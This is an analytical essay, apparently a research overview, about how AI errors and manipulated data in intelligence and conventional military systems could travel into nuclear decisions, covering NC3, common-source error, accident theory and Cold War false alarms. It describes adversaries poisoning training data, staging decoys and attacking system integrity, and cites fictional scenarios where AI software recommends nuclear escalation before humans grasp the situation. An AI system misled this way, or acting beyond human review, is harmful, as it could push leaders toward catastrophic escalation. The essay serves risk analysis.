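# How AI errors and manipulated data in intelligence and conventional military systems can reach nuclear decisions

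## What feeds a nuclear decision besides nuclear command systems

Nine states possess nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In some, one leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while in others a collective body may have to approve it. The people who decide see very little of a crisis themselves and depend on satellites, radars, analysts, field commanders and advisers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of the work of processing this information. AI here means software that picks out vehicles in satellite images, merges data from many sensors, or summarises documents and drafts assessments.

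Public debate about AI and nuclear weapons has mostly concerned whether a machine might one day launch them, and several governments have pledged that humans will keep that decision. But a leader could still base the decision on false information from an AI system in an intelligence agency or a conventional military unit, if that system is faulty or has been fed manipulated data. Nobody has publicly shown that any nuclear decision has rested on an AI error. The concern comes from how states make these decisions and how much of the information they use comes from outside the nuclear forces.

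### NC3 and its five functions

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which a leader receives warning, consults advisers and gives nuclear orders. The American system is the best documented. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces it to the 1950s, when the United States and Canada built fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle to watch for Soviet bombers. It has since grown piecemeal, without an overall design. By one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. All of them serve two conflicting demands, that an authorised order must always get through and that an accidental or unauthorised launch must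 never happen.

US doctrine divides the work into five functions, which the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, explains roughly as follows:

- Force management: assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying the nuclear forces.
- Planning: developing and modifying plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting, assessing and sharing information on forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and events of interest around the world.
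- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using nuclear weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to use the weapons, to stop using them, or to disable or destroy them.

Most outside information comes in through situation monitoring. Cortino and Murphy list its sources as sensor data, field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources. Apart from some of the sensor data, this information comes largely from people and systems whose main work is not nuclear.

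Nuclear planning also depends on information from outside nuclear command systems. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of its 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, describes how regional military commands nominate targets alongside US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the command responsible for nuclear deterrence. Engineers model each target using intelligence about its design and construction, and the Defense Intelligence Agency stores the resulting "vulnerability number" in a database that serves all of US military intelligence. A wrong entry about what a building is, or how strong it is, could be in the database long before anyone consulted a nuclear plan that relied on it. When a president considers using nuclear weapons, advisers also explain the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications, which requires information that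 early-warning radars can't provide.

Shanahan complains that even the fullest official descriptions of NC3 leave out much of what matters. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, but across all the services a "staggering number" of other networks, platforms and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. He gives no count. A nuclear-adjacent system is one outside NC3 whose output can influence a nuclear decision. An intelligence platform, a conventional ship's radar or a planning tool at a regional headquarters can be one.

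### Decisions in minutes and decisions in weeks

How much such systems matter depends on how much time is available. A land-based intercontinental missile can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes. Detecting an attack that is already under way is called tactical warning, and the United States does it through its Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment network. Satellites detect the missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars track the missile through the middle of its flight.

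The Department of Defense breaks the process into four steps. Surveillance detects and reports an event. Correlation combines the sensor data with intelligence on all potentially hostile events. In the warning step, staff hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check whether what their displays show is valid, and intelligence can further corroborate the readings. In the assessment step, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, combines the sensor information with a personal judgement of whether it is valid, and the result goes to the president over an emergency conference line. Even in this fastest and most specialised part of the system, intelligence from elsewhere enters at the second step, may enter again at the third, and can influence the commander's judgement at the fourth.

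The main protection against a single bad sensor is dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must confirm an attack. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, treat this as a condition for raising any alert. The official handbook has softer wording, in which two independent sources "help clarify the operational situation". In both versions the rule applies to detecting missiles and does not require two independent grounds for believing that an adversary is preparing to fire them.

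That second belief belongs to strategic warning, which covers signs that somebody is preparing an attack, such as unusual activity in an adversary's military posture. Intelligence supplies most of this evidence, and leaders may have days or weeks to weigh it. Sources use the term differently. Saltini and colleagues also include launch detection in "strategic warning", and Hayes's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (2026) uses "strategic early warning" for warning of a nuclear missile attack. The distinction between preparation and attack is worth keeping whatever the labels, because different systems supply the evidence for each.

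Leaders have the least time to decide under launch on warning, a posture in which a state keeps missiles ready to fire within minutes so that it can launch them before incoming warheads land. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) name Russia and the United States as states with this posture. By their account, France has no such policy or capability, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would slow any launch. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, and the short distance a missile would travel between them can reduce the time to decide.

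Nuclear-adjacent systems matter in fast crises as well as slow ones. When missiles are in the air and a leader has minutes to decide, few new outside reports will arrive, but earlier reports have already shaped what everyone in the conference expects. When a decision takes weeks, almost everything the leader knows about the adversary has come through nuclear-adjacent systems. There is also far more time to find a mistake in that information, and more time for the mistake to spread into other people's reports.

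### Direct integration and indirect pathways

SIPRI's researchers distinguish three places where AI could raise nuclear risk. The first is NC3, including early warning, targeting and decisions on whether to use nuclear weapons. The second is delivery platforms, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. The third is all non-nuclear military uses of AI.

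Putting AI inside NC3 is direct integration. An indirect pathway is a chain of steps through which the output of a nuclear-adjacent system influences a nuclear decision. Suppose an image-recognition model mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers. An analyst includes the count in a daily summary, a planning tool raises its estimate of the adversary's readiness, and a week later an adviser tells the president that the adversary has been dispersing its missiles. No AI was used in NC3, and by the last step nobody in the room may know that AI contributed to the assessment. Shanahan considers that ignorance a danger in itself, because a leader who does not know that a model shaped the assessment has no reason to ask how reliable the model is.

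Sources disagree about how far direct integration has already gone, though much of the disagreement is over definitions. In September 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he called indirect integration "all but certain". The same month, Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear weapons systems for decades. They include rule-based software that identifies a missile launch and its trajectory, which many people today would call an ordinary computer program. They also include Pathfinder, a tool NORAD uses to fuse data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one operating picture. Pathfinder is hard to classify as direct or indirect integration.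 It looks like direct integration because it serves a command that warns of nuclear attack, but much of its data comes from sensors that were not built for nuclear warning.

Saltini and colleagues go further and think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. They partly base this on OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This is weak evidence, because testing a language model on research tasks, or for its knowledge of nuclear matters, is very different from connecting it to a warning system. Their better evidence is the 2025 statement to Congress by General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, who called AI central to the modernisation of NC3 while insisting that human judgement would remain final.

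Most of the AI that matters for indirect pathways is decision-support software, which helps a human decide. SIPRI's researchers divide it into systems that describe a situation, predict events or recommend actions. Descriptive systems organise data so that a unit can see what is going on around it. Predictive systems look for patterns to anticipate events. They may do well where physics governs the outcome, as with the impact point of a ballistic missile, but badly where they must infer an adversary's intentions from its movements. Prescriptive systems propose courses of action, so they come closest to making the decision. However, a descriptive system can also push a commander towards escalation merely by how it words or lays out its output, without appearing to give advice that the commander might resist.

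### Entanglement

Indirect pathways are harder to block because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Entanglement is the sharing of sensors, bases, weapons or communications by the two forces, and it is normal in the United States. Saltini and colleagues quote a 2015 finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that most NC3 systems support both nuclear and conventional missions.

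Early-warning satellites are the standard example. The United States uses them to detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and their data can trigger missile defences. They are therefore useful in a regional war fought with conventional missiles and indispensable for warning of a nuclear strike. If an adversary blinded one to help win a regional war, Washington could think the adversary was preparing a nuclear attack. Chernavskikh and Palayer describe a scenario in which a state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

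Russia's Iskander launcher fires short-range ballistic and cruise missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. An image-recognition model can correctly detect a moving Iskander battery without identifying which kind of warhead it carries. A person or another program has to infer that from context.

Conventional and nuclear forces are also entangled at bases and radars. SIPRI's researchers cite several cases in which Ukraine used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and early-warning radar, and note that Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly includes drones among the aerospace attacks that could justify nuclear use. The strikes were deliberate acts in a conventional war, and nobody has attributed them to an AI error, but they show that AI in conventional weapons can already affect nuclear forces.

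*Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains that decision-makers use early-warning and communications systems for conventional operations because doing so is convenient, flexible and less costly, although states once reserved such systems for nuclear command. A related CSIS essay, *Surveillance, Situational Awareness, and Warning at the Conventional-Strategic Interface*, describes surveillance, strategic warning, tracking and targeting as merging into a single "ecosystem". This gives commanders one combined picture, which is easier to use than several, but an error in any of the contributing systems can end up in it.

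### Where military AI stands in late 2026

In June 2026 the magazine War on the Rocks asked the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp to revisit their article on AI and nuclear stability from two years before. They judged that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Department of Defense. Some nuclear work continued, for instance on using AI in NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office functions. It had recently used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning for operations in Iran.

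This is reassuring about direct integration but worrying about indirect pathways, because situation monitoring draws on the products of planning and intelligence analysis. The best-known programme is Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to apply computer vision to military imagery. It led to the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines sensor feeds, intelligence and target data for commanders. The Pentagon has also given its staff access to commercial chatbots, and its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for faster adoption in warfighting, intelligence and office work.

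Shanahan thinks the large language models behind chatbots "arguably" pose the more immediate risk, although chatbots may seem the most remote of these from anything nuclear. An analyst can use one to summarise reports for an unrelated purpose, and the summary can then pass into a broader assessment and on into nuclear planning without a label showing where it came from. In 2025 he judged such models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens his point about brittleness but doesn't solve the problem of unlabelled summaries.

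Officials' attitudes have also changed. Mishra and Reiner note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, whereas STRATCOM's 2025 statement presented it as a means to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Chris McGuire, who worked on these questions in the State Department and the White House, told ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that "no AI in NC3" was never the American position and would be a mistake. He thinks AI has to be used throughout NC3, above all in early warning, but kept out of the decision to use the weapons.

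Much less is public about the other eight nuclear-armed states. SIPRI's researchers report that all nine are investing in military AI to make decisions faster and increase autonomy, but that finding is too general to show much about which systems feed which decisions. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who spoke alongside McGuire, called the integration of AI into the American and Chinese militaries "obviously a well-kept secret".

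More can be said about the structure of other nuclear-armed states' systems than about their software. China has a simpler NC3 system than the United States or Russia and no Cold War hardware to refit, so Saltini and colleagues expect it to be able to adopt new technology quickly. Russia, like the United States, runs a sprawling older network under a single decision-maker. India and Pakistan have more centralised arrangements with less infrastructure, so a single failure could have greater consequences. Israel has used an AI system known as Gospel to process battlefield data and make tactical recommendations, though no public evidence connects it to Israeli nuclear decisions. Shanahan believes that some other nuclear-armed states separate nuclear and non-nuclear systems even less clearly than the United States does. If he is right, the United States, which has the most public evidence, may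 be one of the easier countries to analyse.

### Malfunction and manipulation

A false picture can come from an unintended malfunction or from manipulation by an adversary. A model can malfunction because it learned from unrepresentative data or meets conditions unlike those it was trained on, or it can produce a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. An adversary can manipulate a system by corrupting the data it learns from or by arranging what its sensors see. An adversary can also leave the military's software alone and use AI to deceive people. Shanahan gives the examples of a fabricated video of a leader's statement in a crisis and tailored disinformation that distorts the indicators used for strategic warning.

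A malfunction and an adversary's attack may look identical to a leader, but they behave differently. A malfunction may happen outside a crisis and cause a harmless error, and if it recurs, testing has a fair chance of finding it. An adversary chooses when to attack and what error to cause, and can look for weaknesses that testing missed. SIPRI's researchers also distinguish attacks on a system's integrity, which make it give wrong answers, from attacks on its availability, which slow it down or shut it off. A shutdown is dangerous in a crisis, but users can see that it has happened. After an attack on its integrity, a system keeps producing maps and summaries in the usual format, so users may not notice that anything is wrong.

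AI can also undermine deterrence when it works as intended. If it could reliably find submarines at sea or missile launchers hidden in forests, the country that owns them might fear losing its ability to retaliate and feel pressure to strike first. This danger comes from accurate information and is a separate subject from the effects of wrong information.

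## Theory of how an error travels into a nuclear decision

There is no documented case of an AI error reaching a nuclear decision, so any account of how it could happen is theoretical. Analysts base these accounts on what governments have published about warning and intelligence, and on older research on accidents in complex organisations. A useful example to follow in detail is an image-recognition model that mistakes a convoy of fuel trucks for mobile missile launchers, because the first error is small and people have several chances to catch it.

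### From a satellite image to a change of alert

The chain begins with raw data, in this case a satellite photograph of a road. Haze or an unusual angle can make a fuel truck resemble a launcher, and an adversary can create the same effect with decoys. A second photograph, or a radar image of the same road, may reveal the mistake. But if the intelligence agency responds to the first detection by photographing the road more often, the model gets more chances to repeat the mistake, and the rising number of detections looks like a military build-up. AI may already have affected the data without anyone noticing, for example if a program discarded most of the day's images before an analyst saw any.

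The model outputs a label, often with a confidence score. The score reflects how closely the image resembles the model's training examples, so it can be high even when the label is wrong. A model can also repeat an error much faster than a tired analyst could, for example by misidentifying convoys at forty sites in a morning. Analysts can still correct these errors by opening the images, if there are few enough detections to check. When an analyst copies the label into a report without the score, the report starts to lose information about the AI's role.

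In the report, "the model labelled six vehicles as launchers" becomes "six launchers". Somebody may then use a language model to condense twenty reports into a page, and the model may drop a caveat or hallucinate a detail. Chernavskikh and Palayer of SIPRI add that people may overestimate such a system because it is easy to converse with. A supervisor can catch the labelling mistake by checking the image, but not by comparing the summary with the report, because both contain it.

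Staff or software then merge the report with others into a single picture of the situation. This step can involve descriptive, predictive and prescriptive tools, and one tool's output can become the next one's input. For example, a descriptive tool puts six launcher symbols on a map. A predictive tool then raises its estimate of the adversary's readiness, and a prescriptive tool ranks dispersing the bombers higher among a commander's options. In SIPRI researchers' terms, counting launchers is a puzzle, which data can solve, while explaining why they moved is a mystery about intentions. A chain of tools can pass from the puzzle to the mystery without anything marking the change.

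Hersman, Younis and colleagues treat prediction as a separate risk factor because it lets a state act on what it expects an adversary to do instead of reacting to what the adversary has done. If the state disperses its nuclear weapons as a precaution, the adversary may see that as escalation.

The merged picture is also a good place to catch the error, because contradictory evidence arrives there too. Six launchers with no support vehicles or radio traffic should puzzle an experienced analyst. However, a symbol on a map may not show whether a person or a model identified the vehicle.

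By the time of the senior briefing, the intelligence may have been reduced to one sentence, such as "the adversary has been dispersing its launchers since Tuesday." The adviser has heard this from two departments and believes it. A leader who already fears an attack is likely to give it even more weight. Asking how anyone knows could expose the error, but only if somebody has kept the provenance, the record of where the information came from and what processed it. Without that record, the adviser can honestly answer that there are several sources, even if both departments relied on the same one. SIPRI's researchers conclude that decision-support systems affect nuclear risk less by removing humans than by undermining the conditions humans need to exercise judgement. They note that even people who fully understand a system's logic may lack the time to check its output, or may find the data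 too complex.

The leader is more likely to take a precaution, such as raising the alert level of part of the force, than to order a strike. The adversary can see this step, even if it looks minor and reversible. Late in the Cold War, the Yale political scientist Paul Bracken wrote in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* that warning systems had in some respects joined the American and Soviet arsenals into one, because each side detected the other's moves almost at once. In April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American coast, the United States raised the alert at several bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. The Soviet Union apparently noticed, and the submarines soon withdrew.

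Had tensions been higher, the Soviet Union might have raised its own alert in response. If an adversary reacted similarly after the mistake about the fuel trucks, it would really be dispersing its launchers, and accurate sensors would confirm it. Discovering that the first six vehicles were trucks would no longer be enough to calm anyone.

### How common-source error distorts the evidence

The adviser in the example trusted the claim partly because two departments had made it. If both relied on the same model, this was a common-source error, a single mistake that readers take for independent confirmation because it appears in several reports. It can arise when two agencies use the same software, when one agency quotes another without attribution, or when a language model summarises both agencies' reports and presents their agreement as a finding.

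Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The odds that a claim is true after a report arrives equal the odds before it arrived multiplied by the report's weight, which is the probability of seeing the report if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk.

Suppose the odds that an adversary is preparing an attack are 1 to 10,000, and a report of launchers dispersing is 50 times more likely if it is than if it isn't. One such report raises the odds to 50 to 10,000, a probability of about 0.5%. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 50 again, to 2,500 to 10,000, a probability of 20%. But if the second report repeats an AI error in the first, it would have appeared whether or not the adversary was preparing an attack, so the probability should stay at about 0.5%. A leader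 who treats the two reports as independent overestimates the probability that an attack is being prepared by a factor of 40.

Partial dependence reduces the value of a second report nearly as much as full dependence does. If the second report copies the first in half of cases and is otherwise independent, the two together justify a probability of only about 0.9%.

The calculation must also account for deliberate deception. A report has a weight of 50 if, for example, it appears in 90% of cases in which an attack is coming and 1.8% of cases in which none is. If an adversary, or a third party that wants to provoke a crisis, can plant the report in 20% of the cases without an attack, it appears in those 20% and in 1.8% of the remaining 80%, or about 21.4% of cases without an attack. The report's weight then falls to 90 divided by 21.4, or about 4.

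A better model would hardly help, because even if it made mistakes only when an adversary caused them, the weight would be 90 divided by 20, or 4.5. A test without an adversary would not reveal the problem, since it would still measure a weight of 50.

The starting odds also matter. In a crisis they might be 1 to 100, and the same reports would then have very different effects:

| Evidence | Probability if the starting odds are 1 to 10,000 | Probability if they are 1 to 100 |
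|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.5% | 33% |
| Two independent reports | 20% | 96% |
| Two reports sharing one AI error | 0.5% | 33% |
| One report that an adversary can plant in 20% of false cases | 0.04% | 4% |

In the crisis column, mistaking one source for two makes a frightening possibility look nearly certain. Real leaders do not multiply odds, and nobody knows the correct starting odds. The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because a government that distrusted all agreement between its agencies would discount a genuine warning.

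Reports can also reinforce each other without a common source. Bracken argues, from a run of unrelated false alarms in 1956, that several alarming reports arriving together is enough to make people think they are connected.

The American missile-warning network deals with a simple version of the common-source problem automatically. It sends each sensor message over a fast path and also over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. According to the 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analyses, software deletes the second copy so that one detection is not counted twice. A program can easily match two copies of a sensor message, but it is much harder to tell that two assessments, written by different people in different words, both trace back to the same mislabelled photograph.

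### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled are prone to accidents in which small failures combine. Psych Safety's summary of the theory, also titled *Normal Accidents*, describes interactive complexity as sequences of events that are unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible to the people involved. A tightly coupled system has no slack, so a change in one part reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow argued that adding warnings and safeguards does not make some technologies safe, because the additions increase complexity and can create new categories of accident. He used the term "system accident" only for failures that interact in ways the designers did not anticipate. He called these accidents normal because he thought them inevitable in systems with both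 properties, even if they are rare.

Missile warning is tightly coupled because a missile's flight time limits how long people have to respond. Ordinary intelligence work is complex but has much more slack, since an analyst can hold a report overnight and an agency can withdraw one. AI in nuclear-adjacent systems is dangerous partly because it removes this slack. Each time a person pauses to read something before passing it on, they have a chance to catch an error, and automation is attractive because it eliminates such pauses.

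This theory helps to explain Shanahan's four concerns. Two are AI that leaders do not know about and unlabelled output from language models. He also fears that errors could cascade through connected models, so that a minor fault far from the leader has disproportionately large consequences. Finally, he fears that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several systems with little or no human direction, could behave in ways that are hard to predict or control.

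He thinks the four concerns compound one another. Agents would tighten the coupling most, because an agent can act on another program's output without waiting for anyone to read it. He also warns of emergent behaviour, meaning results that arise when several models interact and that nobody programmed into any of them. In 2025, he expected armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt agents but did not claim that they had connected any to nuclear decisions.

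*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) proposes as a threshold that no failure of an AI system should ever have catastrophic consequences. Whether a failure could be catastrophic depends on the model's technical weaknesses, where the system is used in or near NC3, and how much human control and redundancy there is around it.

In a commentary for the European Leadership Network, Saltini writes that narrow AI tools, which each do one limited job in a conventional system, could have unpredictable combined effects if those systems are connected, even indirectly, to nuclear decisions. Testing each tool separately could miss these effects. An image classifier, a logistics planner and a summarising tool could each pass a safety review because none could cause a catastrophe alone, without anyone reviewing what happens when they rely on each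 other.

Adding a backup is the usual engineering response to unreliable parts. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied Perrow's theory to nuclear weapons, has spent much of his career explaining why this can disappoint. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink* he writes of "the problem of redundancy problem", in which each added precaution makes the system more complex. His work identifies three ways in which extra protection can backfire:

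- Common-mode error: the backup fails for the same reason as the original. A second analysis tool built on the same language model as the first would be an example.
- Social shirking: each checker relies on the others. Three reviewers may approve a report because each assumes that somebody else opened the image.
- Overcompensation: people who feel safer take more risks. A commander who believes that software has verified the picture may act on it sooner.

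Sagan developed this argument for guards at nuclear sites, and the intelligence examples extend it. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of the three hypotheses. This is modest evidence from a generic model, but it shows that the logic does not depend on anything specific to nuclear weapons.

Bracken explains why these problems may stay hidden until a crisis. He considers it very unlikely that one faulty part would cause an accidental war in peacetime, because nuclear command systems have heavy safeguards against single failures. But no design can cover all the ways people and machines might react to several errors at once. Going on alert also loosens some of the checks that normally limit overreaction. The STRATCOM instruction contains a small example. Operators of the theatre warning system, which warns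 regional commands of shorter-range missiles, must take two separate actions to release a missile report in peacetime, but Hayes notes that a site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis or war.

Fault trees, which break an outcome down into the events that must occur for it to happen, show a similar effect. In *False Alarms, True Dangers*, a RAND study of inadvertent war between the United States and Russia, Barrett draws one for a launch in response to a false alarm. In calm periods, a fairly serious false alarm has to occur, operators have to promote it to the highest level, and a leader has to decide to fire. In a crisis, minor alarms that operators would normally dismiss can also lead to a launch if operators can't dismiss them before the leader must decide. The number of dangerous false alarms therefore rises even though the sensors are no worse.

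Accident theory has its own weakness, because it doesn't predict how often systems fail. It predicts only that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually fail in some unforeseen way, and no number of uneventful years can refute that. In a passage from *The Limits of Safety*, reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan credits the American military with more success during the Cold War than anyone should reasonably have expected, though less than people believed at the time. He blames the problems on the inherent limits of organisational safety, not on incompetence. The theory allows for some improvement, because coupling can change. Air traffic control, for example, appears to have become less tightly coupled through better organisation and technology.

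### Errors that begin in a conventional war

The false information in the fuel-truck example concerned nuclear forces from the start, but an error about an ordinary military target can have nuclear effects if the target also serves nuclear forces. States were already placing nuclear and conventional systems together during the Cold War (Peczeli and Bahney, 2021).

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment gives the fullest version of this argument. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton 2019) defines an incidental attack as a non-nuclear strike on command, communication or warning equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces, made to weaken the enemy's conventional operations. An example would be blinding an early-warning satellite to win a regional war. The victim may mistake the strike for preparation for nuclear war. It may also fear losing its own nuclear forces unless it uses them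 soon.

Acton gives four reasons why the risk is growing. Non-nuclear weapons are getting better at hitting such equipment. The American nuclear command system relies increasingly on dual-use parts, and the Russian and Chinese systems probably do too. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American system with fewer backups. All three countries are also developing plans for conventional war that include attacking each other's command and warning equipment.

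New weapons can give a satellite or radar a conventional role it did not have before. If the United States deployed long-range conventional gliders, Russia would probably use its early-warning satellites to watch for them, and the United States would then have a reason to attack those satellites in a conventional war.

AI could make this mechanism more likely on either side, although the mechanism works without any error and Acton's essay does not discuss AI. The attacker's targeting software might correctly classify a radar as part of an air-defence network, but its database might omit the radar's role in nuclear warning. The victim's software might classify the strike as part of a pattern that precedes a nuclear attack. Barrett distinguishes two forms of unwanted escalation. In accidental escalation, leaders understand the adversary's limits but their forces cross one by mistake, for example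 by bombing the wrong target. A wrong label could cause this. In inadvertent escalation, leaders deliberately order a strike without realising what it means to the other side, which could happen because of a missing database entry.

Deception could also lead to nuclear use without a false warning of nuclear attack. Saltini describes an adversary exploiting AI in highly networked conventional forces, causing failures that spread from one system to the next. A state whose conventional defences collapsed this way might, in an extreme case, consider limited nuclear use as a last resort to restore deterrence. Its leaders would correctly understand their military position, even though manipulation had caused it.

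Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, illustrates such mechanisms with two fictional wars over Taiwan. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an unmanned Chinese vessel. Chinese software interprets the collision as a provocation, Taiwanese software interprets the response as aggression, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In the other, the AI system on an American warship mistakes a Chinese reconnaissance drone swarm for an attack and destroys several of the drones. Chinese systems then recommend a limited nuclear demonstration, which occurs before human operators fully understand the situation.

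The early steps of both scenarios are plausible, since they require only a misreading and a hasty reply. The last step of the second is much less plausible, because it assumes that people would carry out, or fail to stop, a nuclear recommendation they did not understand. China has publicly endorsed human control over nuclear use and typically stores its warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime. The scenarios help identify points where a crisis could be interrupted, but they are not evidence of how often one would escalate that far.

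### The case that existing defences would stop the error

Many things have to go wrong, and strong barriers have to fail, before an AI error in a nuclear-adjacent system contributes to a launch. Missile-warning sensors are separate from intelligence platforms, so a false count of launchers can't make an infrared satellite detect a rocket's heat or a radar track a warhead. Dual phenomenology requires both detections, so the error could not by itself supply the evidence a launch-on-warning decision depends on.

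People review the evidence at several levels. In the procedures Hayes describes, operators report missile events by voice in a set format, poll the other participants and immediately cancel any report they find to be false. Bracken writes that NORAD and other commands safely handled some 1,500 false alarms from 1979 through 1982. Leaders also have strong reason to doubt a report that points towards nuclear war. This last check is weaker where one leader can order a strike alone, as SIPRI's researchers say is the case in France, Russia and the United States, than where the decision must be collective.

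The slower pathways leave time to check for errors. A government with a week to decide can photograph the road again or ask an ally, and rival agencies may be eager to find each other's mistakes.

AI could also remove errors. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks by using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or find unusual patterns in sensor readings that point to a faulty instrument. Detecting faulty instruments would be especially useful, since technical faults caused several past nuclear false alarms.

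Saltini is wary of AI near nuclear decisions but agrees that it can help in narrow functions with built-in redundancy and human oversight. Faster processing could also give leaders more time to think. Human analysts misread photographs too, so the fair comparison is between AI-assisted analysis and human analysis without AI.

That comparison is the strongest part of the case, but it depends on whether errors stay independent as well as on how many there are. To continue the illustrative numbers, suppose two analysts working separately each raise a false alarm in 1.8% of cases in which nothing is happening. Both will be wrong in about 0.03% of such cases, or once in 3,000. If two offices instead use a single model with half the error rate, both will be wrong in 0.9% of such cases, or once in 110. The more accurate model thus makes false agreement nearly 28 times as common. Using AI to check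 analysts' work instead of replacing them, or using two models with genuinely different data and designs, would avoid much of this increase.

It is also uncertain whether AI gives leaders more time to think. A staff that finishes its analysis in ten minutes instead of an hour can give the leader fifty more minutes to think, or it can recommend acting fifty minutes earlier. SIPRI's researchers expect pressure to act earlier, because armed forces want AI partly to react faster than their opponents.

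### Which pathways the defences cover

The defences are strongest for tactical warning, where a specific physical event either happens or does not. Even there, Barrett describes gaps in dual phenomenology. It does not catch faults that arise beyond the sensors, such as a failed computer chip that generated a false attack message in 1980. It also does not screen out real events that look like a nuclear missile to both satellites and radars, such as the launch of a conventionally armed ballistic missile. Both sensors would correctly detect that launch, and people would have to judge what the missile carried and why it was launched. Agahi notes that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context for that judgement. The people making the judgement will draw on earlier reports from nuclear-adjacent systems.

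Regional missile warning is less strict than warning of an attack on North America. STRATCOM instructs operators to put speed ahead of certainty and accept more false reports because theatre commanders have so little time. Hayes points out that the same satellites and ground stations supply both warning systems, so one fault could affect both.

Strategic warning, which comes mostly from intelligence, has no equivalent of dual phenomenology. Agencies compare sources, and careful agencies ask whether those sources are independent. But multiple human reviewers are a weaker check than their number suggests if they all read summaries of the same model's output. Arms control has a similar weakness. Saltini mentions that wrong or manipulated data used to verify a treaty could make a state appear to have broken it.

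Decisions about alert levels fall between tactical and strategic warning. Leaders can make them on intelligence alone, and may demand less proof than for a launch because an alert seems reversible. The barriers that make an immediate launch unlikely would not prevent a mistaken alert or the adversary's reaction to it.

Keeping AI out of NC3 would not solve this problem either. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* recommends banning the use of AI, and other technologies whose safety can't be assured, in the most critical nuclear systems. It also praises air gaps, which physically isolate a computer from outside networks. An air gap can keep malicious code out of a command system, but an adviser can still repeat a false statement in a briefing.

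Sensors and human review offer the least protection when an AI error causes a conventional clash. If an AI targeting error leads one state to bomb another's early-warning radar, the victim's sensors will report the strike accurately and every human reviewer will confirm it, but no sensor can show that the attacker thought it was hitting an ordinary air-defence site.

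## False alarms and intelligence failures before modern AI

No known historical case runs all the way from a misread image to a nuclear decision, but several contain parts of that chain. Staff recognized false missile warnings within minutes, mostly by checking the sensors, but false beliefs in intelligence work lasted for years, and one became part of the public case for a war.

### Attacks that appeared only on screens

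Early on 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The alarm, which lasted about six minutes, came from an exercise scenario that had got into the live warning computers. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, interceptors took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Meanwhile, officers checked with the satellite and radar sites that would have detected a real attack, and none had detected one.

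The data looked convincing because somebody had written them to imitate an attack. Nobody could have found the fault by studying the display more carefully, which makes this the Cold War false alarm that most resembles deliberate deception. Officers needed a separate record of events, which the sensors provided. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site.

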